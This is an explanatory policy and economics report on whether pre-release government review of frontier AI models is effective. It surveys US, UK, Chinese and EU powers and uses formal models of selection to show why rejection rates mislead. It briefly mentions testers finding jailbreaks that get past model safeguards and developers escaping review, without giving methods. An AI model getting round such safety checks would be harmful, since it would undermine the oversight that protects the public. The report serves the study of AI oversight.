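# Measuring whether pre-release review of frontier AI models works

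## What pre-release review is and what it would mean for it to work

In pre-release review, an official body examines a new frontier AI model before the developer releases it. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It can write software, answer research-level questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Governments want to examine these models before release because attackers can use the same abilities that customers pay for. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from a Washington think tank, links the current US arrangements to Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April 2026. Mythos could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems by itself.

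The UK's AI Security Institute, one of the older review bodies, described pre-release review in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year. The developer gives the testers access to the model, ideally including a version without the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests. The testers ask the model sets of questions, give it practice tasks such as breaking into a dummy computer system, and bring in specialists to probe it by hand. Sometimes they compare people who have the model's help with people who have only a search engine. They then report their findings to the developer. The institute allowed one to two weeks for light automated testing, including the report, and several weeks for the most thorough testing. It thought the science was too new for anyone to certify a model as safe.

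Whether a developer must submit a model at all, and what it must do about the findings, depends on where it operates.

### Legal powers as of December 2026

The US review body is a small centre in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. It tests models with developers' agreement and cannot refuse a release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated the agreements they signed in 2024. All five major US developers were then taking part, although the centre had no permanent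 legal standing. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* listed "voluntary product improvements" among the purposes of the new agreements.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, added a second voluntary arrangement, for cyber capabilities. Under section 3 of the order (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026), agencies develop a classified set of tests, and the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines the capability level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask the government whether a model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and may work with the government to choose those partners. The 30 days therefore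 come before a limited release to selected organisations, and the public release presumably comes later. Section 3(c) rules out reading any of this as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Outsiders know little about how the scheme runs. The administration finalised its framework in August 2026 but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). There is also no public definition of a covered frontier model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

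The federal government has coercive powers outside the review. On June 12, 2026 it issued an export-control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. A developer may well consider that directive when deciding how to respond to a nonbinding request from a government tester.

Britain's arrangement is voluntary too. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in April 2026 that the AI Security Institute works with companies to assess safeguards and "suggest mitigations" (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reported in July that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, wants a regulator that can compel access and set conditions for release. Ministers have not ruled out legislation. But when they announced new AI protections in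 October, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute said they included "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, runs a compulsory review procedure under rules in force since August 15, 2023. According to a comparison by Tech Jacks Solutions, the draft rules covered all generative AI and required every provider to pass a security assessment before launch. The final rules cover only services offered to the public within China, and require the assessment only for services able to sway public opinion or mobilise people. They therefore don't cover a dangerous model that a company keeps for its own use or offers only abroad. The regulator may take down a public service that has not completed the required filing, according to the legal guide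 Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) names the popular chatbots DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot among the services that have gone through the process.

The European Union has the most detailed powers over models themselves. The European Commission exercises them through its AI Office, and they took effect on August 2, 2026. Providers must tell the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, but they do not need its approval to release one. Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, the office may test a model if it doesn't have enough information to judge compliance, or to investigate "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms such as cyberattacks or loss of control over an AI system. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) extends the office's access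 to source code and to the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging that would track what the evaluators do.

If the office finds a serious risk, the Commission may request mitigation and ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, under the European Commission's *Article 93*. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. The implementing regulation also gives the Commission something close to a veto, since it may prevent a provider from putting a model on the market in urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage. This requires a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act, so evidence that the model is dangerous would not be enough by itself. The Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and keeps its formal powers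 for cases where dialogue fails. It sent its first binding requests for information on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

These differences determine what counts as a rejection. In the EU, it would be an order to keep a model off the market, or a request to restrict or withdraw it. In China, it would be a filing that the regulator does not accept, or the removal of a service that never filed. CAISSI and the UK institute cannot formally reject a model, so their rejection rate (rejections divided by cases submitted) is zero whatever their testers find. Differences among the four rates would therefore mostly reflect differences in the law.

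### Effectiveness as a comparison

Effectiveness is the harm that review prevents, compared with what would have happened without it, weighed against its costs. Write H₀ for the expected harm from frontier models in a world without review, H₁ for the expected harm with it, and C for what the review costs. Its net benefit is then

(H₀ − H₁) − C.

H₀ is harder to estimate than H₁ because nobody ever observes the same models being released in the same year without review. H₁ can be partly observed, since some of the harm that occurs under review eventually becomes visible.

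Models would still be tested without pre-release review. Developers test their own models, and some hire private evaluators. The UK institute presents its work as a complement to developers' internal tests. If an official tester finds a flaw that the company's own staff would have found a week later, the review has prevented at most a week of exposure. If the company would never have found the flaw, the review can be credited with preventing all the exposure that would have followed.

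Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute look for "universal jailbreaks", general methods of getting round a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between one model generation and the next, a roughly 40-fold improvement according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. This is good evidence that safeguards improved, but weak evidence that review improved them. Developers had other reasons to strengthen safeguards, such as their reputation. The figure also compares earlier with later models, all from a period when the institute was already testing, so it can't show how safeguards would have changed without review. The institute may still deserve much of the credit.

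The cost term covers security risks and lost benefits as well as salaries and delay. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that review gathers sensitive details about models in federal systems, where those details may attract attackers. Holding back a useful model also does harm, including to people who defend computer systems. In an October speech reported in ANI's *Build machines that serve us*, Narayan said that frontier AI had helped to find and fix more than a thousand vulnerabilities in two British government pilots. If a reviewer had held those models back, the flaws would have remained unless someone found them another way.

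A reviewer can err by letting a dangerous model through (wrongful approval) or by stopping a safe one (wrongful rejection). For a body without a veto, wrongful approval means examining a dangerous model without objecting, and wrongful rejection means raising a false alarm that leads a developer to drop or delay a safe model. Reducing one error tends to increase the other, since a reviewer who objects to anything doubtful will catch more dangerous models but also stop more safe ones. A rejection rate counts correct and wrongful rejections together and leaves out wrongful approvals.

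### Four ways a review can change what happens

Most people think first of review as a way to block a release. For a block to reduce harm, the reviewer must find the danger, have the power to act and use it in time. The effect also depends on other developers. If a competitor releases an equally dangerous model a month later, the block has delayed the danger by only a month. Of the four systems, only the Chinese and European ones include a legal power to block a release.

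A review can also change the model or its safeguards, and the American and British bodies describe their own work mainly in these terms. Testers find an attack that gets past the safeguards and tell the developer how it works, and the developer fixes the weakness before release. In Europe, a provider in talks with the AI Office may offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission may make them binding and close the matter. In each case the model is released and counts as an approval. A count of approvals therefore cannot distinguish a model that had no serious flaw before review from one whose serious flaw was fixed during it, though in the second case the review may have prevented a great deal of harm.

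A review can give defenders time to prepare even if it doesn't change the model, which is much of the reasoning behind the American order. Suppose a new model can find unknown flaws in software that hospitals and banks use. Government agencies get up to 30 days with it, and then trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, get it before everyone else. They can find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers have the model. The order also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding flaws and distributing patches. If nobody patches the flaws during this period, the review only postpones the attacks.

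Deterrence occurs when developers fix, hold back or drop a model because they expect the reviewer to object. It is the hardest effect to see because it happens before the reviewer has a model to look at. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, expects something like it in Europe, citing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as a precedent. Within months of the law's obligations taking effect in August 2023, the Commission opened formal proceedings against X, and later against TikTok, Meta and others. None of these early cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that platforms that might have treated the law as a formality changed course once they saw the Commission investigating. He doesn't measure this change, so his argument is more a plausible account than a finding. It suggests that deterrence needs some visible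 activity by the regulator, though not necessarily a penalty.

A developer that expects an objection can instead try to avoid review by releasing or using a model in a way that the review does not cover. A Chinese company could do this by keeping a model away from the public. A US developer can decline to take part, which is the first coverage gap that the Congressional Research Service lists, ahead of criteria that are too narrow and reviews that are too short. Where the law sets a threshold, a developer can try to stay just below it. Keeping the American threshold secret makes that harder, but it may also weaken deterrence, because a developer that does not know the threshold cannot easily change a model to stay below it. The order lets agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so it is unclear how much developers know.

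### Why a power goes unused

Non-use is the failure to exercise a power to review or to block. It can have three quite different causes.

Deterrence is one of them. In *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, Sabio writes for prospective customers of AppInChina, a firm that helps foreign companies enter the Chinese market. Sabio tells them that the filing can affect a product's model architecture, hosting, content moderation and launch schedule, and that companies do better to build these requirements in from the start. A product prepared this way gives the regulator little reason to refuse it. Sabio has a commercial incentive to make the filing sound demanding, but the mechanism is plausible, and the regulator's records would contain only a smooth approval.

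In other cases reviewers never receive the models. In September 2026 the press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. The UK institute partly confirmed this in a letter that month, which cited Anthropic's statement that only organisations in the US could use Mythos 5.1 at launch. In October Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, which added that ministers had never confirmed any wider loss of access. However brief the gap, British testers could not have objected to Mythos 5.1 at its release, because they did not have it. If the reports are right, Anthropic was not avoiding review, since the US government had asked it to withhold new models. Reviewers may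 also not receive a model because the rules do not cover it.

The last cause is that the body cannot or will not act. It may lack the legal power, money or skill to find the danger, or the politicians it answers to may not want it to object. CAISSI has no veto. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that by November 2026 the centre had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and had no permanent director or recent published research. Two anonymous former officials said that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this could mute the centre's findings, while others think it could bring the centre more influence and money. None of this proves that a dangerous model got past the testers, who may be busy with classified work. But if the centre recorded no objections over those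 months, that would be poor evidence that there was nothing to object to. Europe could have a milder version of the same problem, since Christoph considers the AI Office's unit for the most advanced models small for its task.

A dangerous model would produce zero rejections in each of these situations. If deterrence works, the developer fixes or shelves the model, and the danger never reaches the public. If the model bypasses the reviewer, it is released unexamined. If the reviewer can't detect the danger, or can't or won't act on it, the model passes review and is released as dangerous as before. Only deterrence makes H₁ smaller than H₀, so it counts as success and the other two count as failures. However, a developer may also shelve a safe model for fear of a clumsy reviewer. That is much like a wrongful rejection, and it wouldn't appear in a record of rejections either.

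An empty record is also consistent with a run of harmless models, which would have left the review nothing to prevent. Several causes can apply to the same reviewer. It might deter careful developers, never see the models of reckless ones, and lack the staff to properly test the models it does receive.

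## Formal models: how one rejection rate fits opposite stories

A reviewer that rejects a few models is hardly easier to judge than one that rejects none. Writing the rejection rate as a formula shows why.

### The formula and three imaginary review bodies

Suppose developers finish D dangerous models and S safe ones. They submit a share p of the dangerous models and a share q of the safe ones. The reviewer rejects a share d of the dangerous models it receives (the detection rate) and a share w of the safe ones (the wrongful rejection rate). Then

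rejection rate = (dpD + wqS) / (pD + qS).

If rejected models stay off the market, and developers release everything they don't submit, the number of dangerous models that get out is

D(1 − pd).

An outsider usually sees only the number of submissions and the number of rejections. Those two figures cannot pin down six unknowns. In particular they do not reveal pd, the share of finished dangerous models that the review stops. (For a body without a veto, such as CAISSI or the UK institute, one can count serious objections in place of rejections. The second formula then holds only if developers act on every objection.)

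Now take three review bodies, each facing 100 planned releases of which 20 are dangerous. None of them ever rejects a safe model.

- Body A deters. Developers expect objections, so they make 18 of the dangerous models safe and then submit all 100. The reviewer catches 90% of the 2 that are still dangerous.
- Body B is bypassed. Developers release 18 dangerous models without review and submit the other 82. The reviewer again catches 90% of the 2 dangerous models it sees.
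- Body C is nearly blind. Developers submit all 100 models, and the reviewer catches 9% of the 20 dangerous ones.

| | Body A | Body B | Body C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models submitted | 100 | 82 | 100 |
| Dangerous models among them | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Models rejected | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Rejection rate | 1.8% | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| Dangerous models released | 0.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 |

(Fractions of a model are averages over many such batches.)

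Bodies A and C have identical public records, and Body B looks slightly stricter than either. Without review, all 20 dangerous models would have been released. Body A prevents 19.8 of those releases, only 1.8 of them through rejection, while B and C prevent 1.8 each. The figure for Body A assumes that developers fixed the 18 models because of the review. If they would have fixed them anyway, Body A's record would look the same, but it would have prevented only 1.8 releases.

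Changes in the rejection rate are no easier to interpret than its level. Suppose Body C gets much better tests and its detection rate rises from 9% to 90%. Developers don't change their behaviour at first, so the rejection rate jumps to 18% and 2 dangerous models are released. Then developers learn that the reviewer will probably catch dangerous models, and they fix 18 of them before review. The rejection rate drops back to 1.8%. Anyone comparing the first year with the last would see no change in the rate, although dangerous releases have fallen from 18.2 to 0.2. Both the rise and the fall in the rate came from improvements, but a fall from 18% to about 2% could equally mean that developers had found a way round the review, or that the tests no longer worked on newer models.

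If Body A also mistakenly rejects 2% of safe models, its rejection rate rises to about 3.8%, and slightly more than half of its rejections are mistakes. Under perfect deterrence, every rejection would be a mistake, because there would be no dangerous models to reject. A body that mostly rejects safe models may therefore be deterring dangerous ones very well, though an auditor might conclude that it is useless.

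### Which disputes reach court

Legal scholars have argued about a similar problem for forty years. In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), Priest and Klein asked which disputes go to trial rather than settle, and what we can infer about the law from plaintiffs' win rate at trial. In *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (2025), Klerman and Lee restate the 1984 model and review the evidence on it.

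The model places each dispute on a line according to how far the defendant's conduct fell short of the legal standard. The plaintiff would win every case at or beyond the standard and lose every other case. Neither side knows exactly where its case lies. Each makes an estimate with a normally distributed error, and works out from it the chance that the plaintiff would win. They go to trial only if the plaintiff's figure exceeds the defendant's by more than

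(joint cost of a trial − joint cost of settling) / damages at stake.

Otherwise some payment exists that both prefer to a trial, and the model assumes that they agree on it.

Suppose the plaintiff places the case exactly on the standard, and the defendant places it one standard deviation lower. The plaintiff sees a 50% chance of winning and the defendant sees 16%. That 34-point gap may well be enough for a trial. If both estimates were two standard deviations lower, they would still be one standard deviation apart, but the chances would be about 2% and 0.1%, and the parties would almost certainly settle. Trials therefore come mostly from close cases.

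As the parties' estimates become more accurate, the cases that still reach trial fall closer to the standard, with about as many on one side as on the other, so plaintiffs win about half of them. If a new law favours plaintiffs, the standard moves, the parties settle the clear cases on new terms, and the cases that reach trial are close to the new standard, so plaintiffs still win about half. Priest and Klein concluded that win rates do not show whether the law is generous to plaintiffs. They limited the 50% prediction to disputes in which both sides have equal amounts at stake.

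The basic claim about selection has held up well. In one study that Klerman and Lee describe, experts read medical malpractice files and judged whether a medical error had occurred. Claims where they found an error went to trial 10% of the time, compared with 23% for the others. Klerman found a more direct test in thirteenth-century private prosecutions. For a time, judges took jury verdicts even in cases that the parties had already settled, so he could see how the settled cases would have ended. The rates of guilty verdicts in settled and unsettled cases differed by more than a factor of two. A notable exception is a study of New York contingent-fee cases, which found little or no selection.

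The 50% prediction has held up less well, and so has the claim that win rates allow no inferences. An estimated two-thirds of American cases settle, and in other countries the rate is often 20% or lower. Priest and Klein put the American rate at about 99% because only 1% of cases reached trial, but that figure counts as settled the many cases that judges end on motions before trial. The lower settlement rates imply that parties predict outcomes much less accurately than the strong result requires. Selection is therefore partial, and a change in the win rate can carry some information about a change in the law.

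Siegelman and Waldfogel (1999), in *Toward a taxonomy of disputes*, made better use of the model by using it to explain trial rates and win rates together. It fitted four of their six case types. The same approach makes sense for AI review, because a rejection rate is more informative alongside the share of AI models that developers submitted.

In AI review, the closest equivalent to a settlement is a fix agreed in private. The developer repairs a model that both it and the tester consider dangerous, and releases one that both consider safe, so formal decisions come mainly from disagreements. Europe should roughly follow this pattern if the compliance dialogues that the Commission prefers work. A stricter Commission might then extract more concessions in private and issue no more orders than before. The rate of orders could fall because models had become safer or only because developers had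 learned to predict the Commission, and it could rise because nobody yet knew how to interpret a new rule.

But there is no reason to expect a rejection rate near 50%. A compulsory review also receives harmless models that nobody disagrees about, the developer and the reviewer have very different stakes, and American developers can't predict a classified threshold very accurately. AI review is probably far from the conditions under which selection removes all information, so this literature supports only the modest conclusion that formal decisions are an unrepresentative sample.

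### When a better-informed firm chooses to submit

Carpenter and Ting built a model closer to pre-release review in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007). A firm has a product of uncertain quality. The firm knows whether its early research was favourable, but the regulator knows only how common each result is. The firm can run up to two experiments, and both sides see whether each one succeeds or fails. At each stage the firm can submit the product, withdraw it or run an experiment if it has one left. Experiments and submissions both cost money. The regulator approves or rejects any product the firm submits, and it demands higher quality than the firm does.

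Under the model's assumptions, a product with favourable research becomes acceptable to the regulator after one success, while one with unfavourable research needs two. A firm with no successes never submits, and a firm with two always submits and always gets approval. The regulator's decision is hard when a firm submits after one success, because the regulator can't tell which kind of product the firm has.

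In an illustrative example that fits the assumptions, quality runs from 0 to 1. After one success, a product with favourable research has an expected quality of 0.43, and one with unfavourable research has 0.29. The regulator wants an average of at least 0.36. If favourable research is rare and the regulator approves every product submitted after one success, all firms with unfavourable research submit at that point and the average falls below 0.36. If it rejects them all, it loses the good products. In the equilibrium with early submissions, the regulator rejects some of them at random, just often enough that a firm with unfavourable research gains nothing by submitting now instead of testing again. Those firms submit just often enough to bring the average quality to exactly 0.36, which means that 52% of early submissions are good by the regulator's standard and 48% are bad.

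If a submission costs 0.2 and an experiment 0.005, in the same units as quality, the regulator rejects about 14% of these submissions. If the standard rises to 0.37, the share of these submissions that are good rises to 59% and the share that the regulator wrongly approves falls from 41% to 35%, but the regulator still rejects about 14%. The rejection probability has to make the weak firm indifferent, so it depends on that firm's costs and prospects, not on the standard.

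When submitting becomes more expensive, the regulator takes a firm's willingness to pay as a sign of quality, so it rejects less and wrongly approves more. A falling rejection rate can therefore mean that the regulator has become more trusting.

The effect of testing costs depends on how long the firm has tested. Large firms can usually run experiments more cheaply. A large firm with a weak product is willing to test again, so the regulator needs fewer rejections to discourage it from submitting early. After short testing, wrongful approvals are therefore more likely for large firms and wrongful rejections for small ones. After long testing, the prediction reverses, because a small firm that has paid for a long, expensive programme has shown that it believes in its product. The regulator then approves the product more readily, sometimes wrongly. An earlier draft, *A Theory of Approval Regulation*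 (Carpenter and Ting, 2004), summarised the prediction more simply, as wrongful approvals for large firms and wrongful rejections for small ones.

Carpenter and Ting tested the later version on American drugs. Of 16,723 drugs that had reached human trials and had reliable records, firms submitted only 2,789 to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They had abandoned the rest or left their status unresolved, so any FDA rejection rate describes about one drug in six. Carpenter and Ting counted serious label changes after approval and withdrawals from foreign markets as signs of wrongful approval. Among larger firms' drugs with long development times, wrongful approvals were less common when the firm had more experience, as the model predicts. The opposite pattern for quickly developed drugs was statistically significant only in a sample of 18. They didn't test wrongful rejections, because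 it is almost impossible to identify a good drug that every country has turned down. Overall, the results give decent support to half of a complicated prediction.

The firm-size results don't apply directly to large and small AI developers. In the formal model, the regulator has a veto and sees every experiment, whereas AI developers run many internal tests that no official sees. A drug's quality also stays fixed while the firm learns about it, but an AI developer can retrain its AI model or add safeguards after a bad result, and then test again. Still, if developers know something the reviewer doesn't, a change in standards can change what they submit instead of the rejection rate.

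### Testing costs as a filter

Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, shows how a regulator can keep bad proposals away without ever seeing them. The firm knows how good its product is and the regulator does not. The regulator announces in advance what evidence it will accept. The firm then decides whether to pay c for a trial, knowing that approval would bring it b. A firm that cares only about expected profit goes ahead if

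chance of approval × b > c.

A firm with a bad product therefore does not apply if its chance of approval is below c/b. The regulator can deter such firms by choosing a test that bad products pass with probability below c/b. The test's purpose is then to influence who applies, and its data matter mainly because they make approval unlikely for a firm that knows its product is bad.

*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives a simple example. A trial costs $10 million, and an ineffective drug has a 5% chance of passing. If approval is worth $100 million, a firm that knows its drug is ineffective expects to lose $5 million, so it doesn't run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same firm expects to gain $40 million, so it runs the trial.

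*Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* (Tetenov, 2017) estimates that a final-stage drug trial costs $119.2 million on average and that approval brings an average profit of $802 million. The cost is 14.9% of the profit, so a test that passes 5% of ineffective drugs is more than strict enough to deter companies from trialing a typical ineffective drug. Drugs in the top tenth by sales earn about 5.5 times as much, which lowers the ratio to 2.7%, so the same test would not deter companies from trialing an ineffective drug with that sort of market. These figures are averages, and Tetenov had no cost and profit data for individual drugs.

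If the filter works fully, only good products reach the regulator, so every rejection is of a good product that was unlucky in its trial. A fall in the rejection rate would mean better trials or better products, and would not show how many bad products the regulator was keeping out. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, points out that the deterred firms are completely hidden from the regulator, which makes it hard for the regulator to know whether it could safely relax its rule. If it had a reliable estimate of how many bad products firms were holding back, its best rule would be somewhat looser than the fully deterrent one, letting in some slightly bad products in exchange for approving good ones more often.

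Loosening the standard can raise or lower the rejection rate. Each product becomes more likely to pass, but firms also start to submit weaker ones, as Bates and colleagues (2022) note of drug trials in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*. If approval is worth the same to every firm, the weakest product that a firm bothers to submit has about a c/b chance of approval however strict the test is, where c is the cost of applying and b is the value of approval.

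In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) let firms choose the size of their trials as well, and again find a quality cut-off below which firms don't seek approval. They also count it as an error when a firm doesn't submit a good product because the expected revenue doesn't cover the cost of testing, as may happen with drugs for rare diseases. A strict review could deter small developers from submitting useful AI models for the same reason.

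### Where frontier AI departs from the models

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) ask whether drug-style approval would suit frontier models. In their account, approval regulation combines compulsory testing with the regulator's power to veto a product. It works for drugs because the regulator can identify the product and the firm, can see that development and testing are under way, and knows roughly what might go wrong. Liver damage, for example, is a familiar danger with established measurements. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI meets these conditions yet, but think it might in future.

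Several of the gaps they describe correspond to terms in the rejection-rate formula. If a regulator never sees a laboratory or its models, p falls, as in Body B. If it sees all the tests but the tests miss dangerous behaviour, d falls, as in Body C. Another gap they describe arises when a regulator examines the original model but not a version modified later, so the model in use may be quite different from the one approved.

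This also makes it unclear what counts as a case. Suppose the developers in Body A's world also submit a lightly modified version of each of their 98 safe models, and the body counts each version separately. Submissions rise to 198 and the rejection rate halves to 0.9%, but safety does not change.

Rejecting an AI model may also remove less danger than rejecting a drug. An abandoned drug usually hurts no one. Somebody may steal an unreleased AI model, or the developer may use it internally, which *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models, lists among the main enforcement problems. The formula D(1 − pd) leaves out both risks.

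#### Developers may not know what is dangerous

The theories of Tetenov and of Carpenter and Ting depend on firms knowing something about their products that the regulator does not. AI developers surely know a lot about their models, but outside testers still find attacks that the developers missed. A developer who doesn't know that a model is dangerous has no reason to fix it or hide the danger. If no developer knows which models are dangerous, dangerous models are as likely to be submitted as safe ones. If the reviewer also never rejects a safe model, the rejection rate equals the detection rate times the share of models that are dangerous. The rejection rate is then a better guide to how many models are dangerous, provided that someone can measure detection separately, but review also deters developers less. However, a demanding reviewer can increase what developers know by giving them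 a reason to test more thoroughly before they submit.

The cost filter can also fail when firms are unsure of their product's quality. Tetenov shows that it still works if the gains from approval do not grow too steeply with quality, but he gives an example in which they do. A firm thinks its product has a 90% chance of being bad and a 10% chance of being good. A bad product would earn nothing even if approved, while a good one would earn ten times as much as a product that makes no difference to the public. The firm expects to profit from a trial, although the regulator expects to lose from it. A developer who sees a small chance of enormous commercial success may be in a similar position.

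#### Tests are cheap beside launch profits

Suppose, for illustration, that review costs the developer $1 million per model and a launch is worth $1 billion. The ratio c/b is then 0.1%, so testing costs would deter developers from submitting dangerous models only if the reviewer passed fewer than one in a thousand of them. Even Body A's reviewer passes one in ten. Automation weakens the deterrent further, because a developer can add another test for very little money. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus find in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* that approval standards should adjust for the number of hypotheses tested to the extent that research costs do not grow with that number.

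A regulator could repair the filter by reducing the firm's gain. Bates and colleagues study contracts that cap a firm's reward according to the strength of its evidence. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) considers a regulator that decides how widely a firm may market a treatment. The AI equivalent would be a small release at first and a wider one as evidence accumulates. The American scheme also has a limited release to trusted partners, but the order does not make wider release depend on the evidence.

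Without such a rule, deterrence has to come mainly from the cost of getting caught. Let F be the cost of fixing a flaw, and L the extra loss if the reviewer finds it first, through delay or bad publicity. Fixing the flaw in advance costs F. Waiting costs d(F + L) on average, because the developer pays only if the reviewer finds the flaw. Fixing first is therefore cheaper when

dL > (1 − d)F.

At a detection rate of 90%, L only has to exceed one-ninth of F, but at 9% it has to be about ten times F. The calculation leaves out what the developer would lose if the flaw caused harm after release, which gives the developer another reason to fix it early. Still, it suggests that a reviewer with a very low detection rate will seldom deter much unless developers overestimate that rate. A low rejection rate is therefore better evidence of deterrence when tests with planted flaws show that the reviewer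 catches most of them.

Companies may also behave well to protect their reputation with the reviewer. Carpenter and Ezell observe that drug companies have strong reasons to do so with the FDA, because much of their future profit depends on products it has yet to approve. Frontier developers also expect to bring later models to the same testers. Tetenov's model leaves this out because its game is played only once. The formal models also mostly ignore competition between developers, which could make each of them more reluctant to delay a launch for repairs. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses simulation partly because formal models become intractable with many different actors.

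#### Danger is a matter of degree

Tetenov criticizes textbook error rates for treating large and small mistakes alike, and the three-body example has the same fault. Suppose that 18 of the 20 dangerous models would each do 1 unit of harm and the other 2 would each do 100. With Body B, an average of 18.2 dangerous models are still released. If developers submit the 2 worst models for review, the expected harm is 38 units. If those 2 are among the 18 that bypass review, it is about 216. The rejection rate is 2.2% in both cases, and this time the number of dangerous releases is also the same.

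## Approval and rejection counts from older review bodies

Some real review bodies reject far fewer cases than the imaginary ones above. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) decides whether the US government may carry out surveillance for foreign intelligence. Between 1979 and 2012, it denied 11 of the 33,900 requests it received from government agencies. Critics in the press, universities and Congress called the court a rubber stamp. Bank regulators and, at times, the FDA have faced the same charge. The records of all three are useful here mainly because people have counted the same cases in more than one way.

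### The surveillance court's 11 denials

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) has eleven federal judges, who take turns on duty in Washington a week at a time. It normally hears only the government's side, because notifying the target would reveal the surveillance.

Clarke, in *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?*, argues that the court's approval rate is almost no evidence of how strict its judges are. Applications take work, and the government's lawyers are embarrassed to lose in front of judges they will meet again, so if they can predict what the judges will refuse, they won't ask for it. A stricter court would receive fewer or better applications and still approve nearly all of them.

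This selection differs from that in Priest and Klein's model, where clear cases settle whichever side is stronger. An agency seeking a court order has nobody to settle with. It doesn't file hopeless applications, but it still has to file excellent ones because it needs the order. The approval rate should therefore be near 100% instead of 50%.

This depends on the government's lawyers predicting refusals well. They have had plenty of practice, and the court also indicates its view before they file. Walton (2013), then the presiding judge, described the procedure in two letters to senators, the later one being the *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley*. The government sends a near-final draft at least seven days before it wants a decision. A lawyer on the court's staff checks the draft against the statute, often calls the Justice Department with questions, and writes an analysis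 for the judge that lists any weaknesses. The judge forms a preliminary view, which the staff lawyer passes on to the government. The government can then amend the application, ask for a hearing, file it unchanged or drop it. The annual statistics behind the 99.97% approval rate covered only the applications filed at the end of this process.

Clarke thinks the rate is so extreme because the preview lets agencies repair or give up on an application that has an 80% or 90% chance of success. Without the preview, they might file such applications and lose some of them.

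Other one-sided proceedings have similar approval rates. Clarke reports that courts approved 99.93% of 50,419 requests for ordinary criminal wiretaps between 1968 and 2012. In the year to September 2008, they approved 760 of 763 applications for warrants that let the police search a place and tell the owner later. Connecticut courts granted 90% of one-sided requests for domestic-abuse restraining orders, and the US patent office granted 92% of requests to re-examine a patent. Clarke admits that the last two comparisons are looser, because someone can argue the other side later.

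The wiretap and search figures weaken two popular explanations of FISC's record. A former FISC judge attributed it to the low legal standard for surveillance orders, and journalists attributed it to the large number of Republican appointees on the court. But applicants for wiretaps and delayed-notice searches must meet a higher standard before a politically more varied set of judges, and they succeed just as often. FISC is therefore not unusual, which fits Clarke's theory. The figures also fit the view that all of these courts are careless and that American judges will sign almost anything when nobody argues against it, which Clarke accepts as a credible objection.

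### Counting from the draft

Walton's October letter reported that from July to September 2013, 24.4% of matters submitted ended with substantive changes to the government's information or to the powers granted, because of the court's questions or actions. *On the FISA Court and "Rubber Stamping"* (Lin, 2015) also gives the official count for all of 2013, when the court denied none of 1,588 surveillance requests and modified 34, or about 2%. Walton's count starts from drafts and includes changes to the supporting information, while the official count starts from final filings.

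A 2015 law requires fuller statistics, which the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts now publishes each year in its *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*. The office counts a draft application as denied if the government drops it after learning that the court would not grant it. The table below covers applications for electronic surveillance, physical searches or both, which make up most of the court's caseload. The figures for 2023 and 2024 are sums from the office's reports. Those for 2025 come from the U.S. Department of Justice (2026), which reproduces the office's count.

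| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
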